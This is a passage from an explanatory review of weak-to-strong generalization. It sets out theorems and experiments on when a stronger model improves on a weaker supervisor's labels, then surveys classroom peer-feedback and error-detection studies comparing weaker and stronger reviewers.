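The proof uses the triangle with corners $f$, $g$ and $s$. Since $s is the nearest point to $g$ in the set, a small step from $s$ towards $f$ cannot bring the student closer to $g$. The angle at $s$ is therefore at least 90 degrees, so the square of the side from $f$ to $g$ is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. If the set is flat, like the diagonal line, the gain equals the misfit exactly.

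The theorem holds however bad the supervisor is, but it does not guarantee any improvement if the student can represent the supervisor's errors. For example, a supervisor that answers 9 to both wordings is consistently wrong, so the student can match it perfectly, with zero misfit, and learns to answer 9.

Charikar and colleagues tested the result in simulation, with a two-layer network supervising an eight-layer one, and found that the gain was close to the misfit. They got similar results when small models supervised a larger pretrained one in predicting molecular properties such as solubility. They trained only a final linear layer of the larger model, which keeps the set of functions it can learn convex.

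They also suggest choosing among students trained by different supervisors by taking the one with the lowest value of the supervisor's error minus the misfit. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this rule picked the best of eight students. That student's error was 1.07, though, above the inequality's limit of 0.90, so the theorem's conditions evidently did not quite hold. A second theorem adds error terms for a student that can only approximate the truth and for a limited number of labels.

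The misfit measures only how much the student disagrees with its supervisor, and the student may disagree because it has failed to learn something correct. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two networks, so that the better one supervised the worse, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. The roles also reversed without a swap when there was little pretraining data, because the larger network learned worse features than the smaller one. If the two wordings in the example above were different questions with the right answers 3 and 7, the student would still answer 5 to both and the misfit would still be 4, but the supervisor's answers would be right and the student's would be wrong.

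Language models usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that penalises a model for giving the correct token or label a low probability. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the misfit result to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. Their main theorem still requires a convex set. Without convexity, they obtain a similar result for mixtures of $k$ strong models, with an extra error term that vanishes as $k$ grows.

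### Wrong labels with right neighbours

A student may avoid a supervisor's mistake, even one it could represent, if copying that mistake would make the student get other labels wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) illustrates this with a crude supervisor for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

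This rule would label "an incredible waste of two hours" positive. A student that only counts words can copy the rule perfectly by giving weight only to the two words the rule uses, so it may learn nothing more. A student that works from the meaning of sentences will place the review near other complaints, most of which have the correct label. It can copy the mistake only by treating the review differently from its near-paraphrases or by getting those wrong too, so ignoring the wrong label is easier than fitting it.

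The argument requires the student to be robust, meaning that it gives most texts the same label as most of their neighbours. The wrong labels must also be well mixed with the right ones, which Lang and colleagues express as an expansion condition. Among the reviews that are truly negative, the rule labels some correctly and others wrongly. The condition applies to every large group of the correctly labelled reviews that a student of the given type could single out. For each such group, the share of the wrongly labelled reviews that have a neighbour in the group must be more than $c$ times the group's share of the correctly labelled reviews. With $c = 0.8$, a group with half of the correctly labelled reviews must have neighbours among more than 40 per cent of the wrongly labelled ones. If the mistakes form their own cluster, $c$ is close to zero.

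Suppose the supervisor mislabels a share $\alpha$ of a class, which must be less than half, and the student disagrees with a share $D$ of the labels. For a student that always agrees with itself across neighbours, and does not disagree with the supervisor too often, the theorem gives

$$\text{student's error} \le D + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

If $\alpha$ and $D$ are both 20 per cent and $c$ is 1, the student's error is at most 10 per cent, half the supervisor's. If $c$ is 0, the bound is 40 per cent, the worst case, in which the student keeps all the supervisor's mistakes and every disagreement adds a new one.

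Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, using a linear classifier on top of a pretrained model of sentence meaning. Of the negative reviews that the rule labelled, the rule got 11 per cent wrong and the student got 4 per cent wrong in the worst of five training runs. Of the positive reviews, the rule got 33 per cent wrong and the student 35 per cent. The estimated $c$ was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, so the theory distinguished the class where the student corrected the rule's errors from the one where it did not. This is one small test, and the true values of $c$ may be lower because the search for the worst-connected group was heuristic.

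The student also learned to label reviews that the rule did not cover. It mislabelled 16 per cent of the negative ones and 29 per cent of the positive ones, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

The same reasoning explains why random slips do less harm than consistent misunderstandings. Most neighbours of a randomly mislabelled example have correct labels. But if a supervisor always takes the upper of the two middle values as the median of an even-length list, the neighbours of a mislabelled list are mislabelled too, and a student that treats similar lists alike will copy the mistake.

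A student can even learn a skill that its supervisor lacks, if the supervisor gets the relevant examples right for some other reason. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves this for small image classifiers, and illustrates it with dogs, which can be recognised by an easy sign, the face, or a harder one, the tail. The supervisor is a linear network that can use only the easy sign, so it guesses at random when an image shows only the hard one. But it correctly labels images that show both signs, and with enough of these, a nonlinear student can learn to recognise the hard sign too. The student starts from random weights, so it learns this skill entirely from the training images.

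### Too much training or too many labels

In Oh and colleagues' experiments with plentiful data, the student was almost perfect while it still disagreed with many of the supervisor's labels. When training continued until the student fitted every label, its error rose to nearly the supervisor's level. A large enough network can memorise mistakes, so the student's advantage over its supervisor may depend on when training stops.

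The number of labels can matter in the same way. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a student that has no advantage over its supervisor. Both are linear models with $p$ adjustable weights, trained by the same rule until they fit their data exactly. The student trains only on the supervisor's answers to $m$ new inputs.

If $m$ is at least $p$, the supervisor's labels determine all the weights, and the student copies the supervisor exactly. With fewer labels, many settings of the weights fit, and the training rule picks the smallest. The student then keeps only the part of the supervisor's function that the $m$ inputs determine. If the part it loses contains more noise than signal, the student is better than the supervisor. With too few labels, it loses too much of the signal. The student can outperform the supervisor over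 one range of $m$, over two separate ranges, or at every value below $p$, depending on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary.

But more labels can help in a second model, where Zeinalpour and Najafi give the student more features than the supervisor. When there are fewer labels than features, the student again improves only within a limited range of $m$. When there are more labels than features, the student needs enough features to beat the supervisor, and additional labels then help.

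### Equally accurate supervisors can teach very differently

In the earlier question with two wordings, the right answer is 4. A supervisor that answers 5 and 7 has errors of 1 and 3, so its mean squared error is 5, the same as that of the supervisor that answered 3 and 7. But both errors are now in the same direction, so the student settles on 6 and keeps most of the supervisor's error. Its mean squared error is 4, compared with 1 under the first supervisor, even though the two supervisors are equally accurate.

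Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, develop this into a theory of how to choose supervisors. They divide a supervisor's squared error into a part that the student inherits and a part that it filters out. For a student that finds the best fit within a fixed linear set of functions,

$$\text{student's error} = \text{inherited error} + A$$

$$\text{gain} = \text{filtered error} - A$$

Here $A$ is the error the student would have even with perfect labels, because it cannot represent the truth exactly. If $A$ is zero, the gain equals the misfit.

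In their main example, $A$ is 2, and there are two sets of supervisors. Each set has one supervisor with a squared error of 8 and one with a squared error of 2, for an average of 5. A separate student is trained on each supervisor. In the first set, the student filters out all of the error of 8 but inherits all of the error of 2. This gives students with errors of 2 and 4, which average 3, so they are better than their supervisors on average. In the second set, the student inherits the 8 and filters out the 2, so the students' errors are 10 and 2. These average 6, which is worse than the supervisors' average.

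A developer who combines several supervisors can go wrong by giving the most accurate ones the most weight. A supervisor with large errors that the student would filter out gets almost no weight, although it may be the best teacher. Li and Cai prove that the student's avoidable error can be any number of times larger with these weights than with the best weights. In a simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai leave open how often weighting by accuracy causes this problem with real models.

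#### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

No amount of unlabelled data is enough to predict which errors a student will filter out. Li and Cai show why using an example with three independent coin tosses, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to 1 or −1. One supervisor outputs $2u + z + v$. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so it learns $2u + z$. The true answer is either $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ or its negative.

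In the first case, the term $v$ is the part of the supervisor's answer that is exactly right, and dropping it raises the mean squared error from 3.25 to 4.25. In the second case, $v$ has the wrong sign, and dropping it lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25. The inputs, the supervisor's answers, the student's answers and the misfit, which is 1, are identical in both cases, so without a true label, any method of deciding whether to train the student will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

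A few clean labels are enough to resolve this, because they only have to show whether $v$ agrees with the truth or opposes it. The product of $v$ and a true answer is always positive if $v$ agrees with the truth and always negative if it opposes it, so one clean label is enough here. If the labels are noisy, the number needed increases with the noise and decreases as the difference between the student's and the supervisor's errors grows.

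Choosing how much weight to give each of $m$ supervisors takes more information, but at most $m-1$ numbers are unknown, no matter how many features the student has. With $n$ clean labels, the expected extra error from imperfect weights is at most proportional to $(m-1)/n$. For five supervisors, this means estimating at most four numbers from the labels, which is usually far easier than learning the whole task from them.

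Li and Cai also simulated deciding whether training would help for many supervisors at once, allowing a 10 per cent chance of at least one mistake. About 100 to 110 clean labels were enough when the same piece of information answered the question for every supervisor. When each supervisor needed a separate piece, the number of labels required rose from 175 for two supervisors to 749 for 256 supervisors. If clean labels are plentiful, a developer may do better to train on them alone. Weak supervisors are most useful when there are few clean labels relative to the complexity of the task and some mixture of the supervisors already captures most of the answer.

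### What the student must already know

The misfit theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth. A language model gets this ability largely from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, model what happens without pretraining.

In their model, the right answer to an input depends on a single direction in a $d$-dimensional space, which the student has to find. A random starting direction is almost at right angles to the target. With $d = 10{,}000$, their typical correlation is about 0.01. When the function is of the difficult kind that Yao and colleagues consider and the number of examples is proportional to $d$, the signal is too weak to guide the student. The student fails to learn even from perfect labels, so it ends up worse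 than the weak supervisor.

They represent pretraining by a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which unlabelled data vary the most. The student starts from that direction, and if it is close enough to the target, training moves the student closer despite the errors in the labels. The theorem guarantees this only when the starting direction is within a few degrees of the target, but in simulations it worked from as far as about 50 degrees away.

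The pull weakens as the student approaches the target, and the supervisor's errors eventually balance it. The bound on the student's squared distance from the truth moves towards

$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

where $\delta$ sets the size of the training steps, $G$ bounds the noise in them, and $\mu$ measures the strength of the pull. The supervisor's bias, $\phi$, bounds how far its labels shift the average training step from the one that true labels would give. Smaller steps reduce the first term but not the second, and doubling the bias quadruples the second. This limits what the theorem can promise, though a student may do better than the bound. The theorem also guarantees an improvement on the supervisor only if the supervisor is further from the truth than the bound.

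In this model, the student outperforms its supervisor by starting near the truth and stopping training early enough. The mechanism of Charikar and colleagues cannot explain this gain, because the student can represent the supervisor exactly. In the simulations of Yao and colleagues, well-initialised students quickly overtook the supervisor, levelled off, and then slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's error.

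They also tested hundreds of saved versions of two language models from different points in pretraining. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and their supervisors had about 1 billion. Early versions failed to beat the supervisor, but later ones did, until the gains levelled off. Success correlated strongly with how easily a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from the model's internal features. Some of that correlation is expected because the students were themselves linear classifiers on those features.

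Pretraining need not supply the exact concept. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies a student that must learn a reward that depends on one direction in a $d$-dimensional space. Pretraining has narrowed the search to a smaller space of $s$ dimensions that contains this direction. The supervisor is a small network that specialises in this one task. Its labels let the student find the direction with a number of examples that grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$ and does not depend on $d$.

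In their simulation, $d$ was 1,024 and $s$ was 128. After 10,000 steps, the student's suitable internal units had a correlation of about 0.95 with the target direction. Ordinary training on direct labels for the task, with inputs drawn from the whole space, had not found the direction after 20 million steps. It had also overwritten units that served a related task, while the weakly supervised student kept those units intact. The two methods differ in their inputs and in how they process the labels, so the comparison does not show that weak labels are better than true ones.

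This is elicitation in a precise sense, because the labels select one direction from a space the student has already learned. But the student does not outgrow the supervisor's errors on the task itself. The theorem guarantees that the student matches the target direction only to within a limit that includes the supervisor's error. The student is the stronger model because it also keeps abilities that the supervisor never had.

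### How far the theorems are from language models

All of these results concern models much simpler than a language model.

| Work | Student | Loss and data | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | Convex set of functions, such as a linear layer on fixed features | Squared loss, any data distribution | Student can represent the truth, at least approximately |
| Mulgund and Pabbaraju | Convex set, or mixtures of many strong models | Cross-entropy and related losses | Extra error term for mixtures |
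| Lang and colleagues | Classifier that mostly agrees with itself on neighbouring inputs | Share of wrong labels, data that meet the expansion condition | Supervisor wrong on less than half of each class |
| Oh and colleagues | Two-layer image network | Logistic loss, artificial images with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise | Enough images with both easy and hard signs |
| Zeinalpour and Najafi | Linear model, with fixed random features in one version | Squared loss, Gaussian data | Training continues to an exact fit |
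| Li and Cai | One linear learner shared by all supervisors | Squared loss, with Gaussian data for some comparisons | Training settings do not depend on the labels |
| Yao and colleagues | A single direction passed through a fixed curve | Squared loss, Gaussian data with one dominant direction | Pretraining starts the student near the target |
| Awano and Suzuki | Two-layer network, with only the first layer analysed | Correlation with transformed labels, Gaussian data | Student knows a small space containing the target, and the target function is symmetric |

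The closest match in practice is a pretrained model with frozen features and a new linear layer for scoring or classification. With squared loss and enough data, this meets the first and third conditions of Charikar and colleagues. But developers usually adjust many layers, and the set of functions a deep network can then learn is not convex. Charikar and colleagues found a similar relation between misfit and gain in some experiments with non-convex sets, but they have no theorem for such sets.

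A large language model can also memorise a great many wrong labels, so it is risky to assume that it cannot represent a weak supervisor's errors. The outcome depends on whether the model learns those errors with the time and data that training provides, which the misfit theorem does not address.

Language models also produce long texts rather than single numbers or classes. Two correct proofs can differ in almost every word, and changing one symbol can make a correct proof wrong, so neither squared distance nor a simple notion of neighbouring texts captures correctness well. The theorems cover only students that learn from labels. A student that learns from a judge's scores trains on its own answers, which change as it improves, so the supervisor's errors do not stay fixed as they do in the theorems.

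## Classroom studies of feedback between students of different ability

University courses provide evidence on feedback given as scores and written comments instead of labels. In peer assessment, students mark and comment on one another's work, often because the class is too large for the instructor to do so. Some reviewers are better writers than the students they review and others are worse, so researchers can compare the results of their feedback. Writing ability is a form of solving competence here because the reviewers do the same assignment themselves.

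Students often expect little from weaker reviewers. Patchan and Schunn quote a student who doubted that a weaker writer could give helpful feedback. Whether that doubt is justified depends on which outcome is measured, because a reviewer can mark accurately without writing useful comments, an author can ignore a useful comment, and a student can improve one paper without writing the next one any better.

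### Accuracy of marks

In *Validity and Reliability of Scaffolded Peer Assessment of Writing*, Cho, Schunn and Wilson analysed the marks that 708 students gave one another in 16 courses at four universities. Each student rated several papers from 1 to 7 for flow, logic and insight, using a rubric that described each score.

A single student's marks were not very reliable. Reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between papers on which the raters agree, averaged 0.34 for undergraduates and 0.39 for graduate students. Both figures are higher than the 0.27 for academics who review journal articles. Still, in three quarters of the courses, the marks given to a typical paper varied more than the average marks varied from paper to paper.

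Averaging several marks helps a great deal. If one rater has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ raters has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.34$, this gives 0.67 for four raters and 0.76 for six. The actual figure averaged 0.78 in the courses with six reviewers per paper and 0.55 in those with three or four. Cho and colleagues also had instructors' marks for five of the courses with six reviewers, and concluded that the students' average was as valid as one instructor's mark.

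Reliability measures only agreement, however, and raters also agree when they make the same mistake. Suppose a third of the variation the students agree on comes from the length of the papers, and length is unrelated to quality. Six raters would still have a reliability of 0.76, but their average mark would correlate with true quality at 0.71 instead of 0.87. Adding more raters could not raise that correlation above 0.82. The marking system that Cho and colleagues studied also rewarded reviewers for agreeing with one another, which gave them a reason to guess the consensus.

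These results do not compare good and bad writers as markers. Zong and Schunn (2023), in *Does matching peers at finer-grained levels of prior performance enhance gains*, cite two studies that did, and report that students' own performance had little relationship with the accuracy of their marks when they had a good rubric. A good rubric supplies standards that a weak student might not know, so this finding does not test the strict view, which covers only judges without a rubric.

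### The problems that reviewers find

Writing comments demands more of a reviewer than giving marks does. In an experiment published in 2016, Patchan and Schunn studied 189 students in an introductory psychology course who each wrote a three-page paper on whether a news website had reported a psychological study accurately. They estimated each student's writing ability from university admission tests and grades in composition courses, then divided the students at the median.

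The researchers randomly gave each student author either four reviewers from the upper half by ability or four from the lower half. The authors also came from both halves, so there were four combinations of author and reviewer ability. Authors and reviewers did not know each other's ability. Assistants split the feedback into 7,641 comments and recorded whether each one described a problem, suggested a solution, or did both. They also separated criticism of wording from high-level criticism, such as comments on content, argument or clarity.

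The stronger reviewers found more high-level problems, but only in the weaker authors' papers. A weaker author received an average of 10.7 descriptions of such problems from four stronger reviewers and 7.3 from four weaker ones. For stronger authors, the figures were 8.5 and 8.0. The stronger reviewers therefore responded to the difference in quality between papers, while the weaker reviewers found about as many problems in the better papers as in the worse ones. The two groups of reviewers did not differ significantly in how many high-level solutions they offered.

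Patchan and Schunn (2015), in *Understanding the benefits of providing peer feedback*, analysed the same course from the reviewers' side. Weaker reviewers wrote about as many comments as stronger ones, and of similar length, but praised more and criticised less. Some of this difference may come from what reviewers think a review should contain, rather than from a failure to see faults. In an earlier study, an instructor who taught the subject described about as many problems in good papers as in poor ones, but could presumably tell them apart.

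Other courses show a similar pattern. *The effects of skill diversity on commenting and revisions* (Patchan, Hawk and colleagues, 2012) compared students from the top and bottom quarters of a cognitive science class on a verbal admission test. Weaker writers received 3.9 criticisms per review from stronger reviewers and 2.5 from weaker ones, while stronger writers received about 2.5 from either. *Peer feedback on academic writing* (Huisman, 2018) reports that in a Dutch course, stronger reviewers each made about 2.5 suggestions about content, compared with 1.3 from weaker ones, but the difference was not statistically significant after Huisman corrected for multiple comparisons.

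All these figures count criticisms regardless of whether they were correct, so a reviewer could score well by criticizing everything. Correctness is easier to check in laboratory studies that plant known errors in a text. But earlier studies that Zong and Schunn cite found that student reviewers usually fail by passing over difficult problems or offering no solution, rather than by giving wrong advice. If so, weak student critics may have a low fix rate without a high break rate, and authors would lose little by reading their comments.

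Patchan and colleagues describe an experiment in which experts found an expert's comments more helpful than a student's, but students found the two equally helpful. An expert's opinion of a comment therefore does not reliably show whether the student who receives it will be able to use it.

### What authors do with the criticism

In the 2016 experiment, stronger reviewers found more problems, but weaker writers acted on a larger share of the high-level criticisms from weaker reviewers (38 per cent) than from stronger ones (27 per cent). Two writing experts compared each writer's drafts to see which criticisms had led to a revision.

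The experts also scored each revision 1 if it was an improvement and 0 if it was not. The weaker authors' revisions averaged 0.30 when the criticism came from weaker reviewers and 0.20 when it came from stronger ones, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). The difference was larger for comments that suggested a solution, with averages of 0.33 for weaker reviewers and 0.15 for stronger ones.

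| Authors | Reviewers | High-level criticisms per author | Share acted on | Average quality of revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Weaker | 12.4 | 38% | 0.30 |
| Weaker | Abler | 15.7 | 27% | 0.20 |
| Abler | Weaker | 11.7 | 29% | 0.22 |
| Abler | Abler | 14.0 | 33% | 0.29 |

Patchan and Schunn suggest that weaker reviewers raise problems at a level that weaker authors can handle. For instance, a stronger reviewer might tell a weaker author to consider alternative causal explanations when the author does not know how to construct one. Stronger authors can work out what to do from either kind of comment. The differences in the last two rows of the table favor stronger reviewers, but they were not statistically significant.

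There is a simpler explanation for part of the result. Weaker authors acted on about 4.0 criticisms each from weaker reviewers and 3.7 from stronger ones. If students are willing to make only about four changes, a longer list of criticisms will lower the percentage they act on, however good the criticisms are. This cannot explain why the revisions were worse, unless the authors chose the easiest criticisms from the longer list.

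The effects were also small. For weaker authors, the differences in the share of criticisms they acted on and in the quality of their revisions were both about a fifth of a standard deviation. The interaction between author and reviewer ability explained at most about 2 per cent of the variation in either outcome. Differences between authors accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in whether a high-level criticism led to a revision, and differences between reviewers for only 7 per cent. Most high-level criticisms did not improve the paper, whoever wrote them. Authors acted on about a third, and about a quarter of those revisions improved the paper, so roughly one criticism in twelve led to an improvement.

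The smaller study by Patchan and colleagues suggests the opposite. Weaker writers in that study acted on 2.2 criticisms per review from able reviewers and 1.1 from weak ones. Much of the gap arose because able reviewers wrote more criticisms, but weaker writers also acted on a larger share of the criticisms from able reviewers, roughly 56 per cent compared with 44 per cent from weak ones.

The two studies gave authors different mixes of reviewers, which could matter. In the smaller study, an author usually had reviewers of mixed ability and could use the best comments from all of them. In the 2016 experiment, an author's reviewers were all from the same half of the class, so an author with weaker reviewers had no better comments to use instead. But the smaller study is weaker evidence about the value of the comments, because it had only 18 weaker writers and did not measure whether their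 revisions improved the papers.

Huisman measured improvement directly and found no effect of reviewer ability. In the experiment, 94 first-year students worked in pairs and commented on each other's draft essays. Some pairs had similar marks on an earlier essay, while others combined a stronger and a weaker student. Essays improved by an average of 0.53 points on a ten-point scale from draft to final version.

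Weaker authors improved by 0.89 points with a weaker reviewer and 0.75 with a stronger one. Stronger authors improved by 0.32 and 0.19 respectively. The averages slightly favour the weaker reviewers, but individual results varied so much that the difference between the two kinds of reviewer is uncertain by about 0.7 points either way. This uncertainty is larger than the average improvement, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful difference. The measure of ability was also rough, since students' marks on the earlier essay correlated only 0.24 with the quality of their new drafts.

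### The reviewer's reputation

A reviewer's ability can affect an author even if it has no effect on the comments. Strijbos, Narciss and Dünnebier (2010), in *Peer feedback content and sender's competence level in academic writing revision tasks*, separated these effects by using a fictional reviewer. They asked 89 graduate students to revise texts with planted faults, such as very long sentences and unexplained technical terms. Four groups also read feedback on one of the texts, and a control group did not.

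Students received feedback that was either brief and general or detailed and specific. For each version, the researchers told one group that the reviewer had a record of good writing and another that the record was poor. Students rated detailed feedback from the supposedly competent reviewer as more adequate, but it also provoked more negative feelings. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, students who believed their reviewer was a poor writer did better when they later revised a new text than those who believed the reviewer was a good one.

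Both groups read the same comments, so the result doesn't show whether weak writers give good feedback. According to Huisman, the researchers suggested that detailed advice from a competent peer makes students passive and too reliant on it. A student who distrusts the reviewer has to check each comment, and may learn more by doing so. Each group had only 17 or 18 students, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much. How well students liked the feedback did not correlate with how well they performed, so satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute for measuring performance.

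In the 2016 experiment, student authors did not know how able their reviewers were, so reputation cannot easily explain why weaker authors made better use of weaker reviewers' comments. The students might have guessed their reviewers' ability from the way the comments were written, but the researchers did not test this.

### The narrow range of ability in one class

Reviewer ability may have had small effects in these studies because the reviewers did not differ much on the task they were reviewing. In the 2016 experiment, the two halves of the class were 2.8 standard deviations apart on the combined measure of writing ability. But on the assignment, the abler half's first drafts averaged 17.0 out of 40, less than half the available points, and the weaker half's averaged 14.8.

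The other courses were selective too. In the study by Patchan and colleagues, the weaker group averaged 533 on the verbal part of the admission test, when the national average was between 500 and 510. No reviewer in these experiments was close to being unable to do the assignment, and very few could have been experts, so the experiments compare somewhat better novices with somewhat worse ones. They cannot show how bad a reviewer has to be before the comments become useless, which is the question that matters most for the strict view.

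Rubrics narrowed the range further. Patchan and Schunn gave every reviewer questions to answer, such as whether the author had supported each claim and considered obvious counter-arguments. With these questions, a student who would never have thought to look for counter-arguments only has to notice that there are none. This sort of help can greatly affect what novices attend to. In an experiment that Patchan and Schunn cite in the 2015 paper, students given eight minutes of instruction revised the overall content and structure of a text significantly more than students given none.

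Weak reviewers might have done nearly as well as able ones because reviewing needs little skill, or because the rubric made up for much of the skill they lacked. An experiment would have to vary both the reviewers' ability and the rubric to tell these explanations apart, and none of these studies did. The same question arises for AI judges given a rubric.

### Several students against one expert

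A class can assign several weak reviewers to a draft if one would miss too much. In *You Write Better When You Get Feedback From Multiple Peers*, Cho and Schunn (2004) matched 28 students on a test of basic writing skills, then randomly divided them into three groups. One group received comments from an expert with a doctorate in the topic and eight years' experience teaching similar courses, another from one fellow student, and the third from six. The students then revised their papers, and the expert rated all the drafts without knowing who had written them.

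Papers improved significantly more with comments from six students than with comments from one expert. The group with one student reviewer did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. The experiment does not establish that students are better reviewers than experts, since each group had only about nine authors and there was only one expert. It also varied the number of reviewers along with their expertise. Six reviewers are likely to produce more comments than one, so six experts might have done better still.

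Several reviewers can help because they notice different things. Patchan and colleagues compared different reviewers' comments on the same papers and classed 85 per cent as adding something new, 9 per cent as overlapping and 6 per cent as contradictory. If each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a particular fault, independently of the others, at least one of six reviewers will notice it 88 per cent of the time.

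Averaging several reviewers' marks cancels out random errors, but pooling their comments keeps every error. If six reviewers each make one mistaken criticism, the author has six to recognise and ignore. Pooling comments raises the chance that the author hears about a real fault, but it also requires more judgment from the author. It suits students who are better at recognising good advice than their reviewers are at giving it.

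The broader evidence for using several reviewers is suggestive at best. In a review of earlier research, Huisman found that results favoured working with several peers over one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pooling feedback may also help less with language models, because their errors are correlated.

### Effects on later work

Students can improve a draft by following a reviewer's instructions without learning anything, so Zong and Schunn looked for effects on the next assignment. They analysed 766 students in three large biology courses, each with four or five assignments. Students reviewed four papers for each assignment. The researchers sorted the students into four levels by the marks their peers gave them on one assignment, then tested whether the comments they wrote and received predicted their marks on the next.

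Students who received more words of comment generally did slightly worse on later work, and the decline per word was generally largest when the comments came from the weakest reviewers. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a reviewer can be too weak to help, but the results for the weakest authors make it less clear. For them, one standard deviation more words from the weakest reviewers predicted a next mark 0.09 standard deviations lower, and so did one standard deviation more words from reviewers in either of the top two levels.

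The study was correlational, so the comments may not have caused the decline. Reviewers wrote more about poor papers, and the length of their comments may partly reflect that the writer was struggling in ways the previous mark did not capture. The models explained only 2 to 6 per cent of the variation in the next mark, and the researchers did not correct for the large number of pairings they tested. They suggest that heavy criticism discourages students, but they did not measure motivation.

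The researchers also read a small sample of long comments by the weakest and strongest reviewers. Almost all the comments in both groups contained a criticism, a suggestion and an explanation. If the weakest reviewers' comments were worse, it must have been because of what they recommended or how they explained it, which the researchers did not assess.

The apparent conflict with the 2016 experiment, in which weaker authors did better with weaker reviewers, may come from what each study measured. The 2016 experiment measured revisions of the same paper, while the biology students had no revision stage and moved on to another assignment. A simple comment from a fellow novice may help an author fix a paragraph without teaching anything that carries over to the next paper.

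### What the reviewer learns

The biology students seem to have gained more from writing comments than from reading them. At every level of ability, students who wrote more words of feedback got better marks on the next assignment, when the researchers controlled for previous marks. Each extra standard deviation in words written predicted a next mark 0.13 to 0.20 standard deviations higher. Diligent students probably write longer reviews and work harder on their next paper, so the correlation does not prove that reviewing caused the improvement.

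However, experiments support the idea that giving feedback improves students' own writing. Patchan and Schunn describe one by Lundstrom and Baker (2009) with people learning to write in a second language. Over four training sessions, one group only commented on sample essays, and another only revised sample essays using comments supplied by the researchers. The group that gave feedback improved more in their own writing. In other experiments, students who wrote comments on papers later wrote better than students who only read the papers or only graded them.

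Patchan and Schunn's explanation is that commenting on a paper exercises the skills writers need to revise their own. Faults are also easier to see in someone else's paper, because writers tend to mentally correct their own mistakes as they read. A weak reviewer can therefore learn from commenting even if the comments don't help the author, although reviewers who mostly praise get less practice at diagnosing faults.

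Zong and Schunn used their estimates to simulate what would happen if instructors paired students with peers at their own level instead of at random. After five assignments, matching put the two weaker groups about 0.15 standard deviations ahead of where random pairing would have put them, and the two stronger groups about 0.25 ahead. For the weaker groups, all of this advantage came from giving feedback. Receiving comments hurt them more under matching than under random pairing, because more of the comments came from other weak students.

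This complicates the evidence that peer assessment works. Zong and Schunn cite meta-analyses from 2019, 2020 and 2021 that found students learn from peer assessment, but they usually both give and receive feedback. Huisman's students also did both, so the experiment could not separate the effect of giving feedback from that of receiving it. An AI student that only receives scores or comments gets no practice at writing them, and might gain much less from a weak reviewer than the success of peer assessment suggests.

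## Laboratory studies of how experts and novices detect errors

Laboratory researchers plant the faults themselves or use questions with known answers, so they can check whether a criticism is right, which the classroom studies mostly did not do. They can also measure a reader's hit rate, the share of real faults the reader finds, and false alarm rate, the share of sound passages the reader marks as faulty. A low hit rate limits a critic's fix rate, and false alarms raise its break rate.

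Experts who find more faults than novices have usually done more of the same kind of work, seen more of other people's, and learned more about what counts as a fault. An experiment that only compares experts with novices can't show which of these advantages mattered.

### Faults planted in a letter

Flower and colleagues compared students, teachers and professional writers. According to Becker, participants had to turn a college coach's letter to a colleague about taking part in college sports into a handout for first-year students. Expert writers detected 58 per cent of the planted problems. The students had more trouble detecting them and added many new ones as they rewrote.

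Flower and colleagues gave two reasons why the experts detected so few problems. Once experts found a problem that affected the whole text, they gave it priority and stopped searching for others. And once they had found a great many problems, rewriting everything was quicker than continuing to list them. The 58 per cent therefore partly reflects when the experts chose to stop looking. Their rewriting still removed many of the problems they had missed, but if they had stopped at the same point and sent the author a list of faults instead, the list would have omitted those problems.

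A reader can also be good at finding one kind of fault and poor at another. In their 1987 model of revision, Hayes and colleagues matched kinds of fault to the reading skills needed to find them. A reader needs only to recognise words to spot a misspelling, but must draw inferences to spot a contradiction and imagine the intended audience to notice that the tone is wrong. Novices may do fairly well on spelling but miss nearly all the faults that concern the text as a whole.

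Readers' purpose also affects whether they notice faults. Patchan and Schunn, drawing on the same research, explain that people who read to understand a text notice a fault only if it interferes with their understanding. They then work out what the author meant, move on and forget the fault. A capable reader can therefore have a low hit rate simply because nobody asked them to look for faults.

People need more help to diagnose errors than to detect them. In a 1983 experiment that Becker describes, Bereiter and Scardamalia asked sixth and twelfth graders to mark problems in essays, using green if they knew exactly what was wrong and red if they were unsure. The students then chose from 13 cards with diagnoses such as "Incomplete idea". The cards improved their diagnoses, perhaps because recognising the right description of a fault is easier than thinking of one. In another experiment, younger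 children used similar cards on their own sentences. 74 per cent of them thought the procedure made writing easier, but their revisions usually did not improve the text.

### Missing knowledge or missing attention

Writers and editors of all ages and abilities have trouble correcting errors, according to *Error-Correction in Text* (Plumb et al., 1994). The paper gives two possible explanations: people may not know how to correct the errors, or they may know how but fail to use that knowledge as they read. People who lack the knowledge need to be taught it, but a reminder may be enough for those who already have it.

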